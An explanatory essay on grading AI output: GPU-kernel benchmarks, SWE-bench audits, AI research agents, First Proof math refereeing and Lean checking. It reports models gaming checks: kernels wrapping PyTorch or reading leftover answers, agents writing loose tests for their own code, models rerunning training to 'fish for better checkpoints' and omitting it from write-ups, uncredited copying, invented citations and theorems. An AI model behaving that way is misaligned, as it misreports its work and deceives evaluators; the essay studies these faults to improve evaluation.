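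A model's program can be graded correct without computing the answer in its own kernel. Some programs call PyTorch or one of Nvidia's libraries instead. Others contain a new kernel that never runs, or do nothing, and the grading program reads the correct answer that the PyTorch version left in memory.

### Stricter tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dropped 43 KernelBench tasks because they were poor tests. In one kind, the program averaged a softmax output, which gives the same result for any input because the proportions always add up to 1. Dozens of other tasks finished in a few microseconds on an H100, so the timer mostly measured how long the GPU took to start. After Tri Dao, who created the widely used FlashAttention kernel, pointed this out, Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the tasks, and the running time for ReLU rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab also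 added an option for more varied random inputs, but it still recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand.

Others have tried to measure how much the original tests missed. According to *KernelBench-Verified*, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) used test cases written by a language model and found that KernelBench overestimated correctness on Level 1 by 31%. *KernelBench-Verified* varies the input values but keeps the shapes fixed, on the grounds that a programmer may legitimately optimize for a known shape. It runs each kernel on the standard inputs and then on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. This affected the results on 14% of the problems, and negative inputs caught the most faults.

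After these tests, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two model graders read the code of each one, and both flagged the same six as cheating. A manual review confirmed four and cleared two. This count omits any faults that only one model grader, or neither, noticed. The softmax kernel that writes only zeros would still pass all four of the stricter tests, because none of the input changes brings any output near the tolerance, which is 0.001 in this version.

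*KernelBench-Verified* also changed the comparison with PyTorch. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply matrices much faster by rounding the inputs a little more, and PyTorch users can turn this on with a single setting. KernelBench had left it off, so a kernel that only called Nvidia's library with the setting on would look much faster than PyTorch. With both changes in place, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. Most of the drop came from the setting, which people who run models on these chips would easily notice but which comparing outputs would not reveal.

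Sarkar tested whether varied input shapes would catch more faults. The sample had 24 kernels, 15 of them correct and 9 with mistakes that Sarkar had planted, modeled on those language models typically make. A check with one fixed shape passed all nine faulty kernels. Sarkar then used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. He tested each kernel on 30 inputs in each of two number formats and compared the outputs with a high-precision calculation. Fuzzing caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After Sarkar added one more correct kernel and one more faulty one, the verdicts were the same on five types of GPU.

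The nine faulty kernels are a small sample, and not a random selection of real mistakes. Even if they were random, catching all nine would be compatible with a false-accept rate of up to about 34%. The contrast with the fixed-shape check also looks overstated. One faulty kernel left out the factor of ½ in GELU, an operation common in language models, and so doubled every output. KernelBench's tolerance would catch that on almost any input, so the check that passed it must have been much looser. The case for varied shapes rests on faults like the one in the softmax kernel, which failed on 13 of the 30 random inputs but on none of ten when Sarkar used only regular shapes. Fuzzing therefore catches such faults only if someone includes irregular lengths.

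### When a library call counts as cheating

The largest of these audits, *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), covers 716 kernels. It compared six grading programs, including KernelBench's, with its own more thorough automatic audit. The automatic audit gave a result for 569 kernels, of which 172 passed and 397 failed. KernelBench's check accepted 298 of the 397 failures (a 75% false-accept rate) and rejected 17 of the 172 passes (a 10% false-reject rate). At these error rates, a true 10-point difference between two models would appear as a 1.5-point difference.

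But most of the kernels that failed the audit produced the right output. Among the kernels that KernelBench accepted from the two largest collections, the audit found forbidden library calls in 67% and wrong outputs in 4%. KernelBench doesn't test for library calls, and the ban was Li and colleagues' own interpretation of the tasks, since the original prompts for those two collections contained no general rule against using libraries. Whether the 75% counts as an error rate depends on whether the task was meant to produce a fast result or a new kernel.

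Two reviewers who knew the field examined 120 of the kernels without seeing any automatic verdicts. They disagreed on 29, which a third person settled. Their rules allowed library calls that the task had declared. Under these rules, about 50% of the kernels that KernelBench accepted from the two largest collections were defective, compared with 70% in the automatic audit. One handwritten kernel spent 99.6% of its GPU time in Nvidia's library code. It failed the audit, but both reviewers passed it because its description said that the matrix multiplications were unchanged.

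Even when a task does require new code, models can call existing libraries instead, so similar correctness scores can hide large differences in how much of that code they write. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) asked six models for kernels in FlyDSL, a specialized programming language, and measured the share of computing time spent in FlyDSL code. Kimi K2.6 got 23 operations right, but FlyDSL code took up most of the computing time on only 10. Claude Opus 4.7 got 24 right, and FlyDSL code took up most of the computing time on 26, including some that it got wrong.

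### Proof in place of tests

Martínez and Sorensen argue that no set of tests can be enough to show that a kernel is correct. A kernel could compute softmax correctly except when the input contains one particular number, which random tests would almost never include. They propose formal verification, in which the program comes with a mathematical proof that it is correct for every allowed input and a computer checks the proof, much as Lean does for mathematics.

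They used Kuiper, a language in which the programmer writes a specification alongside the kernel. For matrix multiplication, the specification states that each output is the sum of the products of a row and a column. If the proof checker accepts the program, Kuiper converts it to ordinary GPU code. Coding agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrote almost all of the kernels and proofs, first getting a kernel to pass KernelBench's tests and then proving it correct. The agents produced verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks. An earlier project, ProofWright, had shown that 74% of Level 1 kernels were free of memory faults, but had proved only 14% to compute the right function.

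For 14 of the 100 tasks, all simple operations such as ReLU, the specification fixes the output exactly. The other 86 specifications describe the calculation in ideal arithmetic, without rounding, and set no limit on how far the actual output may be from the ideal one, so a verified kernel for these tasks can still be inaccurate.

Rounding also caused a false reject. On a KernelBench task that multiplies a matrix by a vector, a textbook kernel that adds the products from left to right failed because its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. Each output is a sum of about a million products. If the inputs are between 0 and 1, the right answer is around 260,000, so the error is about 0.02%, roughly twice what the tolerance allows. Martínez and Sorensen switched to a more accurate method of addition, and the difference fell to about 0.03. Both kernels satisfy the same specification. Whether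 the first is good enough depends on what the result is for, so neither the test nor the proof can establish it.

As with a proof in Lean, someone who knows both the mathematics and the language the specification is written in has to check that it describes the intended operation, although the specification is short and can be reused for many kernels. A human reviewer still checked each solution, partly for this reason and partly to rule out slow code. This review was necessary because the agents had repeatedly submitted fake solutions early in the project. Some were wrappers that called the PyTorch version, and others came with the agents' own tests, which had tolerances loose enough for the kernel to pass.

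### Tests that reject correct work

The textbook kernel missed a stated tolerance, but tests for ordinary software often reject correct work for failing to meet requirements that nobody stated. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real problem reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. The grading program then runs the tests that accompanied the original repair, along with older tests to check that everything else still works. The model never sees any of these tests.

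OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an earlier set that had many unfair tests. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

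In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. For one task, the tests import a function by the name the original programmer gave it, `get_annotation`, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that the description didn't mention. One task was based on a repair to a mathematics library that fixed three separate problems. The task described only the last of them, but the tests checked all three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

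These faults are easy to spot by comparing the tests with the description, so it is surprising that three engineers missed them. The later audit had more reviewers, who also knew where to look because they were checking tasks that a strong model kept failing.

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks that o3 struggled with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. So an unfair test favors models that have seen the original fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer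 tasks.

OpenAI later audited that set too, after the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, then investigated each of these. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which often shows whether a vague instruction has an obvious reading. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they saw the automatic analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

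The engineers were stricter than the agents, especially about tests that were too weak. They named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the set, compared with 4.1% in the review with agents. Weak tests accept incorrect solutions, and an audit that starts from failures is likely to miss these. Both figures could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

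OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, scores could not exceed about 70%, but the best model had reached 80.3%. Many of the broken tasks must therefore be passable, because of weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements or prior exposure to the solution. These problems can make a score too low or too high, and the pass rate alone doesn't show which.

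### Machine-learning research

Better tests could fix most of these faults. In machine-learning research, running the code shows whether an experiment works and what result it produces, but not whether the experiment was worth doing or whether the result supports the conclusion. PaperBench, which tests models on replicating published papers, addresses this with detailed rubrics, but a new research question has no finished paper to base a rubric on.

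In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who had written the papers reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables has drifted away from what a model was built for. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 for model usage and separate funds for GPUs.

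The first paper scored 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering was not the reason. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU environments and supplied code that reproduced every result, so a grader that only ran the code would have found little wrong.

The reviewers objected to the reasoning. The agent working on tabular data tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa found the experiments in the other paper bizarre and thought the agent had chosen what to report after seeing the results. Nguyen and his co-authors had worked on their question for months, so he could also tell that the agent's paper added little to two earlier ones.

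These reviewers were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the same questions, and are co-authors of the study. But anonymous conference review can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, although another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar faults.

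The agents also had access to model graders, whose reviews included many of the experts' objections. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. One outside tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues point out that because both papers were bad, it is unclear whether the stricter model graders recognized poor work or simply reject everything.

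*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the measurable goal of inventing a new training method that would beat SDPO, a strong recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and at equal training times the gain from the method itself was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, contrary to its write-up.

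Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of several runs makes a method look better than it is. If the standard deviation is one point, for example, the best of ten runs of a useless method will appear to gain about 1.5 points on average. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye found the problem in the records of what the agents had done. Rerunning the scoring program on the saved models would not have exposed it, because the scores were real measurements.

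The write-ups also overstated how new the methods were, describing the mechanisms at length but barely mentioning the existing work behind them. GPT-6 Astra, a later model probably trained on the SDPO paper, got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, which it presented without naming the source. The records show that it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". A grader who had only the write-up would have recognized SDPO only if they already knew it.

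## Research proofs in topology and other fields, graded by referees

Most research mathematics produces an argument, which a computer can't run or compare with an answer key. A model's conclusion alone is weak evidence that it has such an argument. Problem 8 in First Proof's second batch was whether a symmetry of one mathematical structure extends to a larger one. It does, and three of the four AI systems argued that it does. All three would have matched an answer key, but none of their proofs passed.

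A grader also has to read the whole proof. If a ten-page proof has 20 steps that depend on one another, and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. In the same batch, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) answered a question about probability with a proof that depended on its Lemma 3. The referees constructed a counterexample to that lemma, so only some easy cases were still proved.

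### One topology problem in detail

Problem 7, Sucharit Sarkar's question about contractible spaces, shows what this reading involves. It starts from a word made of letters and their inverses, in which a letter cancels with its inverse. If A is the inverse of a and B is the inverse of b, the word aAbBaA cancels to nothing in two ways. The first letter can cancel with the second, the third with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth. Or the third and fourth can cancel before the others, after which the second cancels with the fifth and the first with the sixth.

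Each way of canceling the word can be drawn as a diagram, with the word along a line and an arc above it joining each canceling pair. Both cancellations above give diagrams in which no arcs cross. Each diagram without crossings is one point of Sarkar's space, and a diagram with one crossing is an edge between two points. For this word, the edge comes from joining the first letter to the fifth and the second to the sixth. If those two arcs are cut where they cross, the ends can be rejoined without a crossing in two ways, which give the two diagrams without crossings. In longer words, a diagram with two crossings is a square, one with three is a solid cube, and so on. A further rule limits which crossings are allowed.

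The space for aAbBaA is therefore two points joined by an edge, which is contractible because it shrinks to a single point. Sarkar asked whether the space is contractible for every word that cancels to nothing and never contains a letter immediately followed by its inverse and then the same letter again.

He and his co-authors had hoped so. They proved in about an hour that every loop in such a space can shrink to a point. They spent another two or three hours trying to prove the same for spheres, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately, "much to their disappointment".

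One word is enough to show that the answer is no, and all four AI systems found one. To check such an answer, a referee has to understand Sarkar's definition, which was new, and then confirm that every diagram in the submission obeys the rules and that none is missing. A missing diagram could reverse the conclusion. For example, the surface of a cube is hollow and not contractible, but if the model overlooked a diagram with three crossings, the space may be a solid cube, which is contractible.

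A quick check for contractibility is to count the points, subtract the edges, add the squares, subtract the solid cubes, and so on. Any contractible space built from finitely many such pieces gives 1. The surface of a cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and filling it in subtracts one solid cube, which gives 1. The submissions used homology, a standard graduate-level tool that counts the holes in each dimension. Someone who had never studied topology could check the list of diagrams with enough patience, but would have to trust the last step.

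Three referees read each submission. ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, proved that the space for its word is a sphere, a stronger result than the others obtained. Two referees rated its submission essentially flawless, and the third asked for a minor correction. The UCLA submission was correct but far too long, and it used "admissible" throughout without defining it. One referee recommended major revisions to the UCLA submission, but the editors settled on minor ones.

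Referees gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Momus, a system from Princeton, the same three recommendations: one "essentially flawless", one minor revision for citations and one minor revision for a mathematical correction. The editors rated ChatGPT's submission essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to Momus's, which used notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect. All four passed, though none included a diagram, which readers in this field would expect.

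### The first batch and the claims made about it

*First Proof* began informally in February 2026, when Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research for anyone to try and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Question 5, in algebraic topology, concerns objects with built-in symmetry and a way of sorting them into layers. The solver has to state a test for how high an object sits in the layers, using only the parts that the symmetry leaves fixed, and prove that the test works. The solver must therefore find the theorem as well as its proof, which leaves nothing to guess.

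Abouzaid and colleagues thought ten questions were too few for a benchmark and set no grading scheme. Companies announced their own results instead. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI, citing feedback from experts, first said at least five of its proofs had a high chance of being correct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later raised this to six, including the topology question. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

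It was also unclear how much of the work the model had done itself. The rules did not allow human mathematical input, but OpenAI said it had run its model with "limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that looked fruitful. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes this statement and calls such input strictly against the rules.

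According to The Sociable, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten questions in the organizers' tests, but experts judged only two correct.

Nobody settled how many questions AI had solved. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences puts the total at six or more and adds that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says "maybe eight", along with thousands of pages of garbage. He describes models that cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. These errors could be anywhere in a proof, whereas a student's proof usually goes wrong where the student got stuck, so a referee knows where to look.

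### How the second batch worked

For the second batch, the organizers ran the tests themselves and recruited referees. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

The contributors promised not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. Before testing began, each also wrote down what was new in their proof and how hard they thought the problem was. The organizers then chose ten problems, balancing fields, locations and difficulty.

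OpenAI's entry was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a short prompt that asked for a complete and rigorous proof. The other three entries were harnesses from universities. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the models in the difficulty filter, so Momus started from a model that had already failed every problem. The filter included other GPT-5.5 models but not ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because OpenAI did not offer it on terms that kept the problems confidential.

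The contributors suggested referees for their own problems. After several rounds of invitations, the organizers had three for each problem, 30 in all. The referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. The submissions had random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written each one. Each submission went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, but had to make their own judgments.

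Abouzaid and colleagues define the four grades as follows:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreement is about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out would take significant work to repair.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Only the first two count as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions matters most. When referees were unsure about an error or gap, the editors asked them to imagine that a mathematician with the right background had repaired it. If the referee would trust the repair without checking it, the submission needed minor revisions. Otherwise, it needed major ones. To apply this rule, a referee needs a good sense of what is routine in the field.

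The editors also said that a correct and comprehensible proof should be graded "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations. A correct proof can therefore pass even though a journal might reject it for copying another paper's ideas without credit.

### Results by system

The editors turned the referees' reports into one verdict for each of the 39 submissions:

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
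|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | minor | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | no output | flawless | flawless | reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
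| 8. Matroids and tropical geometry | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major | reject | major | reject |
| **Passes** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Model costs** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

Technical faults may have lowered two of the four totals. ProofCouncil produced nothing on Problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. The editors thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have passed, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. This may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven". The Momus team reported that at least four of its calls showed signs of a timing fault that had corrupted the runs.

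The time mathematicians took to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Problem 6 took two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort, yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Problem 4 took Larry Guth about two weeks, using a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it.

Referees sometimes have to decide what counts as an answer, as they did for Problem 3. The task is to find the values of *p* for which a weighted sum of coin flips, each succeeding with probability *p*, reaches its average with probability at least *p*. The contributors had only a partial answer, for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil did not cover that range, but it proved the inequality for other values, including a family that appeared to be new, and found counterexamples for nearly all *p* above 1/3. All three referees recommended minor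 revisions.

UCLA researchers later reported that a newer system passed all ten problems. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, this total includes a partial solution to Problem 3, and a model verified the proofs, so the total isn't comparable with the referees' verdicts.

### Where the referees disagreed

The referees made 100 recommendations on the 39 submissions. The UCLA submission on Problem 7 was the only one that some referees recommended passing and others did not. Each referee may be less reliable alone than this agreement suggests, because they were in the same building and could discuss the mathematics.

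The referees had more trouble with the boundary between major revisions and rejection. ProofCouncil's submission on Problem 8 relied on a supposedly known fact. One of its two citations proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how to prove it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. Two recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection. The editors chose rejection, which made no difference to the score.

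### Typical faults

Many submissions were careful about the routine parts of a proof but vague about the hard ones. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at Problem 8 was lucid and covered easy material at length. The crucial step was a single paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to the claim. This would look like a normal proof to someone outside the field, because mathematicians also skip steps their readers know. Only a specialist can tell whether the standard arguments are enough.

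ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also invented a theorem for Problem 4. It attributed the theorem to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by Guth and deduced the required result from it in a few lines. The paper exists, but the proposition is not the theorem quoted, which was essentially the problem itself. Anyone could discover this by opening the paper. Momus's invented definition on Problem 10 was harder to spot. Momus cited a paper that predated the concept in the generality the problem required, and a referee recognized this from knowing the history of the subject.

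Other false citations hid open problems. On Problem 3, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a lemma to sources that don't contain it. A slightly weaker form of the lemma would imply an unproved version of a known conjecture. A reader who didn't know the conjecture might have taken the lemma for a technicality.

The referees flagged missing or incorrect references in more than half of the submissions. The worst case was Problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands (strips with a half-twist whose ends are joined) that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had settled in a 2025 paper. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two of them reused even his labels (B, T, D and H) without citing his paper, and the third cited it only as background for a different part. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected one of these submissions immediately, but all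 three passed because the mathematics was right.

A proof can also be correct but answer the wrong question, and the person who posed the question is best placed to catch this. Before entering the second batch, ProofCouncil's developers tried it on open problems from other mathematicians. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) report in *ProofCouncil* that the people who posed the problems reviewed 21 outputs. Five were complete solutions, two were promising, eight contained useful partial progress, and four had no apparent errors but little substance. The other two correctly solved an easier version of the problem.

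Referees accepted some of the unusual arguments. On Problem 5, ProofCouncil used a new argument to prove a slightly stronger intermediate result than the human one, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. On Problem 9, which asked for a way to interpret certain numbers by counting, three systems each passed with a different answer, and none of these matched the contributors' answer.

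### The cost of writing and grading a proof

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 per submission, while ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem, mostly because it called GPT-5.5 Pro many times. One copy of the model wrote the proof and another criticized it. The first could also use a panel of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro) or an agent with computer algebra software. ProofCouncil failed to run on one problem. On the other nine, it passed six and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed four. Schmitt and colleagues report that ProofCouncil's critic was useful but made two clear mistakes, accepting the flawed proof of Problem 8 and rejecting the sound proof of Problem 3.

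The human work cost much more than a single model call. If all 30 referees attended both days of the meeting, they spent 60 working days on 39 submissions, or about a day and a half per submission. Even at $500 a day, that would be about $770 per submission, not counting the editors' time or the work of writing and refereeing the original problems. Repairs would cost extra, and one referee estimated that fixing ProofCouncil's submission on Problem 10 would take an expert between two days and a week.

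IMProofBench, a private set of research-level proof problems, reduces this work by grading in two ways. Each problem requires a proof, which human experts have to read, but can also include subquestions that a program can grade. A subquestion based on Problem 7, for instance, might be how many points, edges and squares the space of a particular word has. A program could then test many models on the subquestions, and the experts would have to read only a selection of proofs.

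A model can count the pieces correctly and still give a bad proof, which is the usual weakness of short-answer questions. Grading both the subquestion and the proof can show how often this happens. Subquestions also don't suit every problem. Of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch, four are yes-or-no questions and four state the result and ask only for a proof, so someone would have to invent a subquestion with a hard-to-guess answer for those eight.

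### The third batch

First Proof ran its third batch in October 2026, with ten new problems whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long. Thirty referees graded the anonymized submissions over two days at Carnegie Mellon University. This time, they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a submission counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5.

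A wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank submission or a result acknowledged as partial scored zero. The penalty was meant to discourage systems from wasting referees' time. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. Siege, a system from Anthropic, submitted nothing on five of the ten problems.

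First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems:

| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra by itself | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra by itself cost $36. Both cost less than the corresponding entries did in June. Humanize, the only entry built on a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000, and all its submissions contained major errors.

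The count of correct proofs leaves out much of what the new scoring measures. In that count, Siege's five blank answers are equivalent to five wrong proofs, although the scoring was designed to rate blanks higher. The count also leaves out citations and readability. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, and that a third of ProofCouncil's responses had a negative average score for exposition.

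ProofCouncil rose from six to nine, and the OpenAI model rose from five to seven. These gains probably reflect real improvement, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed.

### Limits and safeguards

Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate. If the second batch were a random sample of research problems, ProofCouncil's six passes would be compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Its lead over ChatGPT 5.5 Pro depended on two problems that only it solved and one on which it failed to run. The organizers partly make up for the small sample by covering many fields and publishing the problems, submissions, referee reports and logs, so that readers can judge individual proofs. They also keep adding batches and plan the next for January 2027.

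The referees came from the contributors' circle, and at least one contributor seems to have graded submissions to his own problem. A referee for Problem 2 complained that a submission had cited other papers but "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The missing paper was Schwartz's. A contributor knows the problem especially well, but may favor proofs that resemble their own. As safeguards, submissions were anonymous and each received at least two reports. Referees also passed unfamiliar arguments on Problems 5 and 9, which suggests that they did not simply reward familiar proofs. But they knew that every submission came from an AI system, and on Problem 7 they compared the submissions with one another, so a proof's grade could depend partly on the other submissions.

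The editors had discretion over the final verdicts, as the different outcomes for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Momus on Problem 7 show. They published their reasons along with the referees' recommendations, so anyone can see where editors and referees differed. In the third batch, a numerical threshold replaced much of this discretion, but one harsh referee can now make a submission fail. Scores of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, which is below the threshold.

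First Proof had no funding for its first batch, but by the second it had received unrestricted donations from OpenAI, whose model it was testing, and from Anthropic, which entered the third batch. The donations help cover the costs of creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, but do not pay the editors or the foundation's directors. First Proof runs the tests itself, hides the systems' names from the referees and publishes its expenses. A company could still influence the project by threatening to stop donating, but it would struggle to change the grade of a particular proof.

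None of these safeguards makes refereeing faster. First Proof capped submissions in the second batch at 12 pages, so referees had to read at most 1,200 pages to make the 100 recommendations, or about 20 pages each per day. AI companies now produce much longer proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a 1,147-page proof, announced in October 2026, that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is mathematically well defined. At 20 pages a day, one referee would need about 57 working days to read it. OpenAI is letting a committee of five physicists decide what to do with the proof, and they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that proofs may soon arrive faster than people can review them.

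## Proofs checked by computer

First Proof's referees spent about a day and a half on each submission, much of it looking for steps that fail. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a computer checks every step, and the expert mainly has to read the statement.

### What Lean checks

In Lean, a theorem is a piece of code with a statement and a proof. One of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős concerns a function called the totient, which counts the whole numbers from 1 to *n* that share no factor with *n* except 1. The totients of 3 and 4 are both 2, and the conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of neighboring numbers match in this way. It could be written like this:

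```
theorem equal_totients (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ n : ℕ, N < n ∧
      Nat.totient n = Nat.totient (n + 1) := by
  sorry
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and introduces `N`, which can be any whole number from 0 up. The next two lines are the claim that some number `n` larger than `N` has the same totient as `n + 1`. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the end of the third line marks the start of the proof. Because `N` can be arbitrarily large, the claim implies that there are infinitely many such pairs. The last line, `sorry`, is a placeholder for a missing proof, which lets people write down problems they can't solve.

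To solve the problem, a model replaces `sorry` with instructions such as "apply this known theorem" or "split into two cases". Lean expands them into a complete low-level proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. The proof can use anything in Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that have passed the same check.

A model could still try to cheat, for instance by redefining the totient to make the statement trivial, or by using a debugging option to skip the kernel. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator requires the statement, and every definition it depends on, to be identical to a trusted copy. It then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel and allows only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out `sorry` and any other added assumption.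 The evaluator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox that isolates the submission. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely has bugs but expects false accepts to be exceedingly rare.

Lean can also catch mistakes that model graders miss. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) had gone through several independent AI reviews before GPT-5.6 Sol wrote it in Lean over eight days. On the second day, the work exposed gaps in two cases that none of the reviews had found, and the model repaired them.

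### Whether the statement is right

The kernel can't check whether a statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone left `N < n` out of the example above, Lean would accept the number 3 as a complete solution.

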